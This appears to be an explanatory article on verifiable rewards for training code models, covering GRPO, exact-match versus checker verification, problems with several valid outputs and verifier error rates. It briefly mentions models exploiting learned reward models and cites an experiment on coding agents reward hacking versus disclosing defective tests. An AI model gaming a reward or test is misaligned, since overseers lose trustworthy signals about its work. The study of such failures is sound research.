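# Checking program outputs for reinforcement learning rewards: unique answers, checkers and verifier errors

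## How a program's output becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer program calculates the reward used to train a language model, replacing a human rater or a second model that imitates human ratings. The language model attempts the same task several times. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answer with little computation, by comparing a final number with a stored one in mathematics or by running the model's code and examining what it prints in programming.

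The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models. *Tulu 3* kept the usual reinforcement learning objective but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. It applied this function to mathematics questions and to instructions that a script can check, and left code for later. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made the approach popular with the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's training data included about 17,000 contest-style programming problems. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

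All of this assumes that the marks are right, which is harder to guarantee for programs than it sounds. The difficulty arises in the steps between a problem statement and a reward.

### From problem statement to reward

Take a common exercise in scheduling. The input lists some tasks and some prerequisites, and the program has to print an order in which someone could do every task without starting any of them before its prerequisites. Such an order is a topological order. Each prerequisite is an "edge", written as a pair of numbers with the earlier task in front. A small test input might look like this, with the number of tasks and the number of edges on the top line:

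```
4 4
1 2
1 3
2 4
3 4
```

Task 1 must come first and task 4 last. Tasks 2 and 3 can go in either order, so "1 2 3 4" and "1 3 2 4" are both correct.

The model being trained, called the policy, receives the problem statement and writes a response, typically a long stretch of reasoning that ends in a program. Each response is called a rollout. The training system extracts the program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops unknown code from damaging the machine or reaching the network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of this step in a couple of dozen lines of Python. The function writes the program and its tests into a temporary directory, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if any test fails or time runs out. According to a comment in the code, a production system also needs a hardened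 sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review. The time limit protects the machine and also tests efficiency. Contest problems require an efficient method, so a program that would take an hour to print the right answer counts as wrong.

For each test input the sandbox captures whatever the program prints, and something then has to judge that text. In the simplest arrangement the training system holds one stored answer per input, the reference output. It comes from a reference solution, meaning a program that the dataset's builders trust to be correct. The system accepts the new output if its text equals the reference output, usually after ignoring differences in spacing. This rule is exact match. Two recent papers on reinforcement learning for code, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) and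 *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), give the standard reward in the same form. For a program C, test inputs I₁ to Iₘ and reference outputs O₁ to Oₘ:

R(C) = 1 if Exec(C, Iⱼ) = Oⱼ for every j from 1 to m, and R(C) = 0 otherwise.

Exec(C, Iⱼ) is the output of program C on input Iⱼ. A program that fails on any input gets no reward. Large developers also use this all-or-nothing rule. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a competitive programming environment that compiles C++ solutions, runs them on problem-specific tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise.

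### From rewards to a change in the model

The training algorithm compares each reward with an expected reward, because another success on a problem the policy nearly always solves carries almost no information. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model and 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* used it with rule-based rewards and 16 rollouts per question. GRPO is still used for contest programming. For example, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) used it to train a model with 30 billion parameters.

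If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, with a cap on how far a single update can move.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the scheduling problem and two of them pass. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If fewer programs passed, each one that did would get a larger advantage and be reinforced more strongly. Some systems use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because subtracting the mean removes any constant shift and dividing by the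 standard deviation removes any change of scale.

If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one group, leaving aside the cap and other regularizing terms, equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favors the rewarded rollouts and the average direction that favors the rest. With k rewarded rollouts out of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when four rollouts pass, 0.33 when only one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail.

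Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and rollouts are independent, all G of them get the same mark with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but about 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded success rates of a small Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. They found that 44% of problems would give no update at a group size of 8, and 17% at 64. These percentages are for mathematics and one fixed model, so a coding run will have its own, but the formula implies that unanimous groups become more likely in any run as p approaches 0 or 1.

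One remedy is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has mixed results. When its team added this step last, after several other changes, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 points.

Another option is partial credit, where the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes, so that a group of failures still contains differences. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the all-or-nothing reward on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and found no benefit. With GRPO, one model solved 44.2% of held-out problems on a single try after training on partial credit and 46.4% after training on the strict reward; for the other two the gap was at most 0.3 points. The paper's explanation is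 that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and so outscored a program that needed only a small repair. The researchers also had a language model sort the failures on 392 problems where no rollout in the group had passed every test. On 225 of these problems, partial credit promoted a program with an unhelpful approach while demoting one that was close to a full solution. These results make a fair case for keeping the strict reward, at least with algorithms of this type and models of this size. However, the strict reward makes each test verdict matter a great deal, because one wrong rejection turns a 1 into a 0 and shifts the mean against which GRPO measures every other rollout in the group.

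### Judging outputs and choosing inputs

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* states that the reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and the reference outputs are trustworthy. Anyone who builds such a reward therefore has to determine whether each output is right for its input and whether the test inputs represent all the inputs the program might meet.

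Exact match can reject a correct program on the four-task input. Suppose the reference solution printed "1 2 3 4". A correct program that places task 3 before task 2 prints "1 3 2 4". Both outputs are correct, but the formula's equality test accepts only the reference output. Exact match is safe when the problem statement allows exactly one output for each input. Otherwise, the training system needs a checker, a program that reads the input, the submitted output and often the reference output, then decides whether the submitted output is correct. Contest organizers also call it a special judge. For the scheduling problem, it would confirm that every task appears once and that no task comes before its prerequisite.

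Storing every acceptable answer is rarely practical. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a dataset of contest problems with rebuilt tests, give the example of topological ordering, where n tasks can have up to n! valid orders. Ten tasks with no prerequisites have 3,628,800. Some problems have no fixed output to store because the program must exchange messages with a judge program, called an interactor, while it runs.

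Even with a perfect checker, a wrong program can pass if the test inputs don't expose its error. For example, a program might ignore the prerequisites and print the task numbers in increasing order. On the four-task input it prints "1 2 3 4", which is a valid order, so the checker must accept it. An input in which task 2 must precede task 1 would make this program fail. Inputs must also obey the problem's rules. If task 1 requires task 2 and task 2 requires task 1, no valid order exists and no program can pass. Careful builders therefore run an input validator, a program that tests each input against the constraints in the problem statement.

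Good test inputs are hard to get because the contest sites that supply the problems mostly keep their tests private. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. It then had one of its earlier models write programs that generate inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. It used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that known wrong solutions failed.

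The term "verifier" covers the test inputs, the time and memory limits, and the exact match, checker or interactor that judges each output. A defect in any of these parts reaches the policy in the same form, as an incorrect reward of 0 or 1.

### Counting a verifier's errors

A false negative is a correct program that the verifier rejects, such as the one that printed "1 3 2 4". A false positive is an incorrect program that the verifier accepts, such as the one that printed the task numbers in increasing order. To measure how often each occurs, Wang and colleagues treat a set of tests as a classifier. They take up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each problem, run them all, and compare the verdicts with the known labels. Invented counts for the scheduling problem might look like this:

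| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Incorrect programs | 5 (false positives) | 95 (true negatives) | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts (here 60%), and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that it rejects (here 95%). Both rates are needed, because a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect true negative rate. Wang and colleagues take a low true positive rate mainly as a sign of flawed tests, and a low true negative rate mainly as a sign that the tests cover too few cases. This is a useful first guess, but a careless checker can accept wrong outputs even when the test inputs are excellent.

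The share of rewards that go to correct programs depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the two rates. With the counts above, a policy that is right half the time gets about 92% of its rewards for correct programs. If the policy is right once in a hundred attempts, 1,000 rollouts contain 10 correct programs, of which the same verifier accepts 6, and 990 incorrect ones, of which it accepts about 50. Only about one reward in nine then goes to a correct program. The rates can also change. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas the policy's programs keep changing during training.

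## When a problem has only one correct output

A problem statement defines a relation, which is the set of pairs (x, y) where x is an input that the constraints permit and y is a correct output for x. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to study how to pick a correct program from many that a language model has written. The valid set V(x) contains all the correct outputs for x. A program p is correct if p(x) belongs to V(x) for every permitted x. The output for x is unique if V(x) has exactly one member.

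Suppose the task is to return a positive element of a given set. For the set {1, −1, 3}, V(x) contains both 1 and 3. If the task is to return the largest element, V(x) contains only 3. Dai and colleagues call a problem exact if V(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input, and inexact otherwise.

An inexact problem can still be perfectly clear. If the task is "Return a positive element", any positive element is correct. An ambiguous statement, however, can be read as defining different relations between inputs and correct outputs. In "find three distinct elements of a list that sum to zero", for example, "distinct" might refer to positions in the list or to values. A checker can accept any correct output, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the problem statement.

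### Unique inputs and unique problems

The same problem can have one correct output for some inputs and many for others. For example, a topological order of tasks is unique exactly when some path visits every task, with each task a direct prerequisite of the next. Such a path fixes the position of every task. Without one, any valid order contains two neighboring tasks with no prerequisite between them, and swapping them gives a second valid order. A program can therefore test whether the order is unique by finding one valid order and checking that each task is a direct prerequisite of the next.

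Adding "task 2 before task 3" to the four-task input from the previous section creates such a path, and only "1 2 3 4" remains valid. If a dataset builder kept only inputs like this, exact match would never reject a correct order, but the tests would miss some faulty programs. With a path through every task, exactly one task is ready to start at each step, so a program never has to keep track of several. A faulty program that stores only the latest ready task would therefore pass. On the original four-task input, it would overwrite task 2 as soon as task 3 became ready, print "1 3" and stop.

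Such inputs are also rare among random ones. Suppose a generator fixes a hidden order of ten tasks and includes each of the 45 possible prerequisites with probability one half. The order is unique only if all nine prerequisites between consecutive tasks are present, which happens in one of every 512 inputs on average.

Many problems have some inputs with one correct output and others with several. For example, a problem might require any valid order, or the word IMPOSSIBLE if none exists. Every input with circular prerequisites then has one correct output, while most other inputs have several. Exact match is safe for every test input that might be added later only if all valid inputs to the problem have one correct output.

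### Questions that allow only one answer

Problem setters can often choose whether a problem is exact. The table lists five questions about the same tasks and prerequisites, with their correct outputs for the four-task input.

| What the setter asks for | Correct outputs | Work compared with finding any valid order |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid order | 1 2 3 4 or 1 3 2 4 | The same |
| Whether a valid order exists | YES | Slightly less |
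| The fewest rounds, if tasks in one round can run in parallel | 3 | About the same |
| The number of valid orders | 2 | Far more |
| The lexicographically smallest valid order | 1 2 3 4 | Slightly more |

The last four questions each have one answer for every input. Yes/no answers, counts and optimal values are unique because each is a single fact about the input. There may be many shortest routes between two cities, but they all have the same length. Counts can have thousands of digits, so problem setters often ask for the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime such as 1,000,000,007. This remainder is also unique.

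Choosing the lexicographically smallest order is an example of a canonical form, a rule that selects one member of V(x). The smaller of two orders is the one with the smaller number at the first position where they differ. Complexity theorists use the same idea. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* (2017) starts from a relation R and assigns each input x a canonical solution s(x), with (x, s(x)) in R.

Setters can also restrict the inputs. They might ask for the two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and guarantee that exactly one such pair exists. The input validator then has to check that this is true of every test input.

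Any such rule has to appear in the problem statement. Suppose a dataset builder changes the reference solution to always print the smallest order but leaves "print any valid order" in the statement. V(x) is then as large as before, and exact match still rejects correct programs.

Forcing a single answer can change what the problem tests. Asking only for the length of the shortest route removes the need to record the route, so a model trained only on such questions gets no reward for learning that step. A yes/no question makes guessing easier. A program that guesses at random passes ten independent yes/no tests about once in 1,024 attempts, and a program that always prints YES passes any test suite without a NO case. Asking for the number of valid answers can make an easy problem very hard. A program can find one valid order in time proportional to the size of the input, but no known method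 counts all valid orders in polynomial time for general inputs.

Canonical forms also differ in how much computation they require. The usual scheduling method repeatedly takes any task that is ready. To produce the smallest order, it must take the lowest-numbered ready task each time, which requires a priority queue and slightly more running time. The other textbook method, a depth-first search that builds the order from the end, solves the original problem but doesn't work for the canonical version without changes.

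The change is larger for graph isomorphism, where the task is to relabel the nodes of one network so that it becomes identical to another. Checking a proposed relabeling only requires comparing the connections. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives the lexicographically smallest relabeling as an example of a canonical solution. Showing that a relabeling is canonical also requires showing that no smaller one exists. The paper treats this as a separate task, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a verifier with limited computing time.

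A problem that is easy to solve isn't guaranteed to stay easy when only one of its valid outputs is accepted. Randomized algorithms often return different valid outputs on different runs. *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems* (2017) called it the major open question whether every search problem that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time also has a polynomial-time algorithm that almost always returns the same output for a given input. The paper proved a weaker result, with a slower algorithm that works for infinitely many input lengths and only on average over the inputs.

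### Different texts for the same answer

Even when a problem has only one correct answer, programs can print it in different ways. One program might print "YES" and another "Yes", or one might leave a space at the end of a line. A verifier can handle this by normalizing, which means converting both the submitted and reference outputs to a standard form before comparing them.

Normalization is correct if it gives two texts the same standard form exactly when they express the same answer to the given problem. Too little normalization makes the verifier reject correct programs, and too much makes it accept wrong ones. For instance, deleting every space would make "1 23" equal to "12 3", so it is safer to split each output at the spaces and compare the pieces. Ignoring letter case is harmless for a yes/no answer but wrong if the task is to recover a case-sensitive string.

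Many apparent cases of multiple answers come from differences of this sort. Dai and colleagues searched CodeElo, a benchmark of 408 contest problems, for statements that explicitly allow more than one output. They found 64, then dropped 33 in which only letter case could vary. They also quote CodeElo's report that about 30% of problems lack a unique correct output, roughly twice the share their search found. Any such percentage depends on which outputs one treats as the same and on whether the statement must mention the alternatives.

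Numbers need more care because the same number can be written in different ways, such as "1/2", "2/4" and "0.5". A verifier can recognize that these are equal by reading each as an exact fraction. This fails for one third, which has no finite decimal form, so a program that prints 0.333333 is close but not equal. Wang and colleagues therefore note that a problem with a single answer may still need a checker that allows a small numerical error.

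Setters can avoid the issue by asking for a fraction in lowest terms or by converting the fraction to a whole number. To convert the true answer a/b, they fix a prime M that does not divide b and ask for the number z from 0 to M − 1 such that b × z and a leave the same remainder when divided by M. With M = 7, one half becomes 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1. All correct programs then print the same digits. However, the conversion requires solvers to know modular division, which may have nothing to do with the main difficulty of the problem.

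### Agreement between programs as evidence

If V(x) has only one member, a program can judge every output for x by comparing it with one stored string, without any problem-specific logic. Someone still has to obtain that string. A reference solution can produce it for a contest problem, but a problem that a language model has just invented may not have a reference solution.

When a problem has only one correct output, programs can be checked against each other instead of against a reference answer. Two correct programs must print the same output, so if two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, that is some evidence that both are right. *UCoder* (2025), a method for code generation without reference answers, states the assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

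The strength of this evidence depends on how often wrong programs agree with one another. Put all programs that behave identically into one group, and let πᵢ be the probability that a program sampled from the model falls into group i. For an exact problem, all correct programs form a single group c. Dai and colleagues write the probability that two independently sampled programs are correct, given that they agree, as

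P(correct | agree) = π_c² / (π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²).

Suppose half of the sampled programs are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors, each with probability 0.05. The formula gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025), so agreement raises confidence from 50% to about 91%. Now suppose the problem has several correct outputs and the correct programs are also spread evenly over ten behaviors. The numerator becomes the sum of ten squares, 0.025, and the denominator becomes 0.05. The probability stays at 50%, so agreement provides no information.

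#### How rStar-Coder labels outputs

*rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset of 418,000 contest-style problems from Microsoft Research Asia and two universities, gets most of its expected outputs from agreement among sampled solutions. About 38,000 of the problems were written by human experts and have known solutions, which the builders ran to get the outputs. For each of the other 380,000, which are synthetic, they sampled 16 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and ran them all on at least 50 inputs of varying size. If enough of the solutions matched one another on every input, the builders accepted both those solutions and their outputs.

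The usual threshold was 60%, or at least 10 solutions out of 16. For problems derived from Codeforces problems with a difficulty rating above 1600, the builders lowered it to 40%, or at least 7 out of 16, to avoid losing too many hard problems. Seven is not a majority, so the evidence for these labels is weaker. About 24% of the 1.57 million synthetic problems passed the filtering.

To test the labels, the builders took 64 expert-written problems with known solutions and 3,150 test inputs. They chose an output for each input by majority vote and compared it with the known solution's output. The vote was right for 96.8% of the inputs. When they asked GPT-4o to write inputs and outputs without running any program, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. This is strong evidence for running programs instead of asking a model to predict what they would print. The test is weaker evidence about the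 labels for the synthetic problems, because expert-written problems are more likely to be stated clearly.

Accuracy per output can also overstate the reliability of whole test suites. If 3.2% of outputs were wrong independently of one another, about 80% of suites with 50 inputs would contain at least one wrong output, which would fail every correct program under an all-or-nothing reward. The errors probably cluster in problems that the model misunderstood, which would leave most suites with no errors and a few useless. *rStar-Coder* fine-tuned models on the accepted solutions, where a wrong label does less direct harm than in a reward.

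Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, used voted outputs as rewards for reinforcement learning. They took the most common output for each input, however small its share of the vote. On 500 existing problems with trusted tests, the vote was right for 94.4% of outputs with 4 sampled solutions, 94.7% with 8 and 95.1% with 16, so quadrupling the number of solutions removed only about an eighth of the errors. Mixing models helped more. In a separate comparison, four solutions from one DeepSeek model gave 89.9% accuracy, while two from that model and two from a Qwen model gave 92.6%. This suggests that many of the remaining errors are mistakes a model makes repeatedly.

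Wu and colleagues also had people inspect 150 of the synthetic tasks, and the voted outputs were correct for 87.3% of them. Nearly all of the wrong labels came from tasks that required a function but never specified any printed output, so the expected output was blank. The team added a filter for this case.

#### When programs share an error

Voting fails if the most common behavior is wrong. In one CodeElo problem that Dai and colleagues examined, GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07 and made one particular error with probability 0.23. Two sampled programs were therefore more than ten times as likely to share that error as to both be correct.

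One response is to give no answer when agreement is low. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups sampled programs by their outputs and returns a program only if the largest group exceeds a threshold. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, this cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to under 2%. On manual inspection, the remaining errors came from misread problem statements, a mistake that many samples can share.

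A training run that rewards agreement can reinforce shared errors. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for programs whose outputs matched the consensus and 0 for the rest. In the best case, the average success rate on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.8% to 36.9%. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6% across the four training setups. The margins of error are several points wide, but the share fell in every setup. Launer and colleagues attribute the lack of deeper improvement to programs that agreed on wrong answers and so earned rewards. Problems with several correct outputs cannot explain it, because LiveCodeBench excludes them by design, as Dai and colleagues point out.

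#### When V(x) is large

The method fails on problems with many correct outputs, even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose all 16 sampled solutions to the scheduling problem are correct, but eight use a queue of ready tasks and eight use depth-first search. On the four-task input, these methods can print "1 2 3 4" and "1 3 2 4". Each output then has a 50% share, so a 60% threshold discards a sound problem. If 11 solutions use the queue, the method keeps the problem and stores a valid output, but it counts the other five correct solutions as wrong. Exact match will then reject every new program that prints the same order as those five.

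Without a threshold, a wrong output can win the vote. If ten correct programs split evenly among five valid outputs while six programs share a bug, the wrong output gets six votes and each valid output gets two. The usual *rStar-Coder* threshold would reject this case, since six out of 16 is 38%. The threshold prevents some bad labels, but it also biases the dataset toward exact problems and toward problems where most solutions happen to break ties in the same way. *rStar-Coder* defines a valid solution as one that reproduces the expected output exactly, so its tests reject any other valid output.

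Dai and colleagues use agreement for inexact problems by asking the model for two programs. One lists all of V(x), and the other works backward from an output to the inputs that could have led to it. If the two programs agree, the tool treats the list as correct and accepts any candidate solution whose outputs appear in it. This works best when V(x) is small. For large sets, the tool asks for a partial list and treats an output missing from it as inconclusive. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system of cooperating programming agents, instead accepts generated tests for a problem with several answers only if a custom checker supports them.

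### Uniqueness and ease of checking

Whether a problem has only one correct output doesn't determine how hard its outputs are to check. A unique output is easy to compare with a stored answer, but can be very hard to judge without one. A problem with millions of correct outputs can still have a quick and reliable test for each one. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Cheap to check without a stored answer | Costly to check without a stored answer |
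|---|---|---|
| **One correct output** | Product of two matrices | Number of perfect matchings |
| **Often several correct outputs** | Topological order | Shortest traveling-salesman tour |

Two matrices have exactly one product. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but a randomized test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds can check a proposed product with far fewer. Given matrices A and B and a proposed product C, the test picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

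Here is a small case in which the bottom-right entry of C should be 12 but is 13:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 2  0 |    C = |  4   6 |
    | 3  4 |        | 1  3 |        | 10  13 |
```

With r = (1, 1), Br is (2, 4) and A(Br) is (10, 22), but Cr is (10, 23), which proves that C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (4, 10), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, the two whose second entry is 1 reveal the error.

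A wrong product passes the check with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Once every other entry of r is fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two equally likely choices can make it zero. Twenty independent repetitions miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million, and a correct product still always passes.

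The number of perfect matchings is also unique, but much harder to confirm. Given n workers, n jobs and a list of which workers can do which jobs, a perfect matching assigns every worker a different job. Checking one matching is easy, but doesn't show how many others exist. No known method counts them in polynomial time for general inputs, and the only way to check a bare number is to count again. A setter can still use the problem by keeping the input small. With 20 workers, a reference solution can compute the count by working through the roughly one million subsets of jobs. The grader can then store the count and check every submission against it instantly by exact match.

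A topological order is in the opposite position: V(x) may be enormous, but checking any one order takes a single pass.

The traveling-salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. If the distance between two cities is the same in both directions and the problem statement does not fix a starting point, one shortest tour of ten cities can be written as 20 correct lists, because it can start at any of the ten cities and run in either direction. A checker can easily confirm that a list visits each city once and add up its length. Proving that no shorter tour exists is harder, and no known method does it in polynomial time on general inputs. If a reference solution has already found the shortest length, the checker only has to confirm that the submitted list is a tour of that length. If the setter asks for the length alone, the output is unique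 and exact match is enough.

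## What exact match does when several outputs are correct

Problem 25B on the contest site Codeforces asks for a string of 2 to 100 digits to be split into groups of two or three, with hyphens between the groups. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that generates tests to expose faulty contest programs, uses it as an example of a problem whose outputs can't be checked by string comparison. The string "1234567" has three correct outputs ("12-34-567", "12-345-67" and "123-45-67"), and a string of 100 digits has about 670 billion.

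Two short programs can both solve this problem correctly. The first takes pairs from the left and, if the length is odd, makes the last group three digits long. The second puts the group of three at the front. They print the same text for every even length, but different texts for every odd length from five up. If the reference outputs came from the first program, a single test with such an odd length makes the second fail, because the reward requires a match on every test.

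### Matching by chance and matching by convention

Suppose a test suite contains 20 inputs with two valid outputs each, and a correct program chooses between them at random. The program matches all 20 reference outputs with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Even a correct program that agreed with the reference on each test with probability 0.9, independently, would pass only 12% of the time with 20 tests and 0.5% with 50. Under exact match, adding such tests makes the verifier reject more correct programs, although more tests usually make a verifier more reliable.

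Real programs break ties by a fixed rule, rarely at random, and the rule usually follows from an incidental choice such as the direction of a loop or the type of queue. A correct program therefore passes every test if it shares the reference solution's rule, and almost always fails if it doesn't. Across many correct programs, the pass rate is roughly the share that use the reference solution's rule.

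Suppose the policy writes eight correct programs for the digit problem, and five of them put the group of three at the end, as the reference solution does. A sound verifier would reward all eight, and GRPO would make no update. Exact match rewards five and rejects three, which gives advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. The update then makes the policy less likely to write the three rejected programs, even though they are correct. If all eight put the group of three at the front, exact match gives every program a reward of zero, and the problem looks too hard for the policy.

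The reward thus depends on a convention that isn't in the problem statement, except perhaps as a hint in the sample outputs. This error is systematic. It recurs because it depends on a property of the problem or response, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average it out. Adapting to the convention doesn't teach the policy a generally useful habit either, since the reference solution to the next problem may break ties differently.

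Some reference outputs follow no rule that a solver could discover. In problem C of AtCoder Regular Contest 191, the program reads a number N and has to print A and M such that N is the smallest positive exponent for which M divides Aᴺ − 1. One short solution prints A = N + 1 and M = N². It works because (N + 1)ᵏ equals 1 + kN plus a multiple of N², so N² divides (N + 1)ᵏ − 1 only when N divides k, which first happens at k = N. For N = 3 this program prints "4 9", and the stored output is "2 7", which is also correct. For N = 1 the stored output is "20250126 1", which contains the date of the contest, so only a program with a special case for N = 1 could match it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents that could report defective tests, includes a report on this problem in which Claude Fable 5 noted that no algorithm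 would produce the date.

### How common such problems are

Researchers have counted these problems in two main ways, by comparing the outputs of correct programs and by reading the problem statements.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's report on an early system for contest programming, used the first method. The team ran correct human solutions on every test. They assumed that a problem had several correct outputs if, on any one test, the solutions printed at least five distinct outputs, or at least two outputs each came from more than one solution. By this rule, about a quarter of the 117 validation problems had several correct outputs.

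The thresholds are needed because a single odd output may come from a solution that the contest accepted despite a bug. The rule can still wrongly flag a problem as having several answers if two accepted solutions share a bug. It also misses problems on which nearly all programmers break ties in the same way. If 98 solutions print one valid order and two others each print a different valid order, there are only three distinct outputs and only one repeats, so the rule treats the problem as having a single answer.

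The AlphaCode team kept exact match with loose formatting for the problems it flagged, using the most common human output as the reference. It acknowledged that this could underestimate the model's performance. Accepting any output that some human solution had printed reduced false negatives but led to significantly more false positives. A likely reason is that every bug in an accepted solution then adds a wrong output to the list of acceptable ones.

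Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the second method on a much larger scale in *ScaleBox*, a system for running and judging code during training. They gave a language model, Qwen3-235B, the statements of 34,757 Python problems from a collection by the company PrimeIntellect. They asked it whether each problem accepts several answers, giving example phrases such as "print any of them", and whether it requires comparing decimal numbers within a tolerance. If the model answered yes to either question, the problem counted as needing a checker.

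The model flagged 14.57% of the problems, or about 5,060. Of these, 78.26% had several valid outputs and 21.74% needed a numerical tolerance. A single comparison routine can handle most tolerances. AlphaCode's judge, for example, treated numbers as equal if they differed by less than 10⁻⁵. Problems with several valid outputs usually each need their own checking logic.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the reference solutions to the flagged problems by exact match, and 59.01% failed. The other 41% passed, either because they broke ties the same way as the stored outputs or because the stored inputs had only one valid output.

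A model that classifies problems from their statements never runs a program, so it can miss a problem with several correct outputs if the statement lost the words "print any" when someone copied it from a website. It can also flag problems unnecessarily. The prompt lists "decimals" as a sign that a problem needs a tolerance, but a problem that asks for a price with exactly two decimals may have only one correct output.

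*CodeElo* (2025) estimated that 30% of problems accept several correct outputs, based on a random sample of 100, so the sampling error is about nine percentage points either way. Wang and colleagues put the share on Codeforces at about a quarter. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a paper on judging code with AI agents, prepared 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad and found that six accepted several outputs or asked for an example object as proof. The lowest figure comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), a method for turning problem statements into executable specifications, which rejected 184 of 4,314 Codeforces problems (about 4%) for having several accepted answers.

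| Source | Problems | How the problems came to light | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* | 117 from Codeforces | Differing outputs of correct human solutions | About 25% |
| *CodeElo* | 100 chosen at random | Review of a sample | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 34,757 from several older datasets | A language model read the statements | 14.57% |
| *Beyond the Verdict* | 39 from the USA Computing Olympiad | The team prepared a judge for each problem | 15% |
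| *AuXSpec* | 4,314 from Codeforces | Rejections during conversion to a new format | 4% |

The *AuXSpec* figure is probably too low, because the builders rejected another 640 problems for other reasons and some of those may also have several correct answers. The remaining figures suggest that exact match is unsuitable for roughly one in seven to one in three contest problems, depending on the source of the problems and whether the count includes numerical tolerances.

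### Wrong stored tests

A reference solution can also fail exact match because the stored output is wrong. *AuXSpec* counted these cases separately and found that for 361 of the Codeforces problems, or 8%, no reference solution reproduced the stored tests. That is about twice the number rejected for having several answers, although some of the 361 may also have many valid outputs, with no reference solution producing the stored one. In the AtCoder problems, the most common fault was a defective stored input, such as one with leading zeros or a stated count that didn't match the data.

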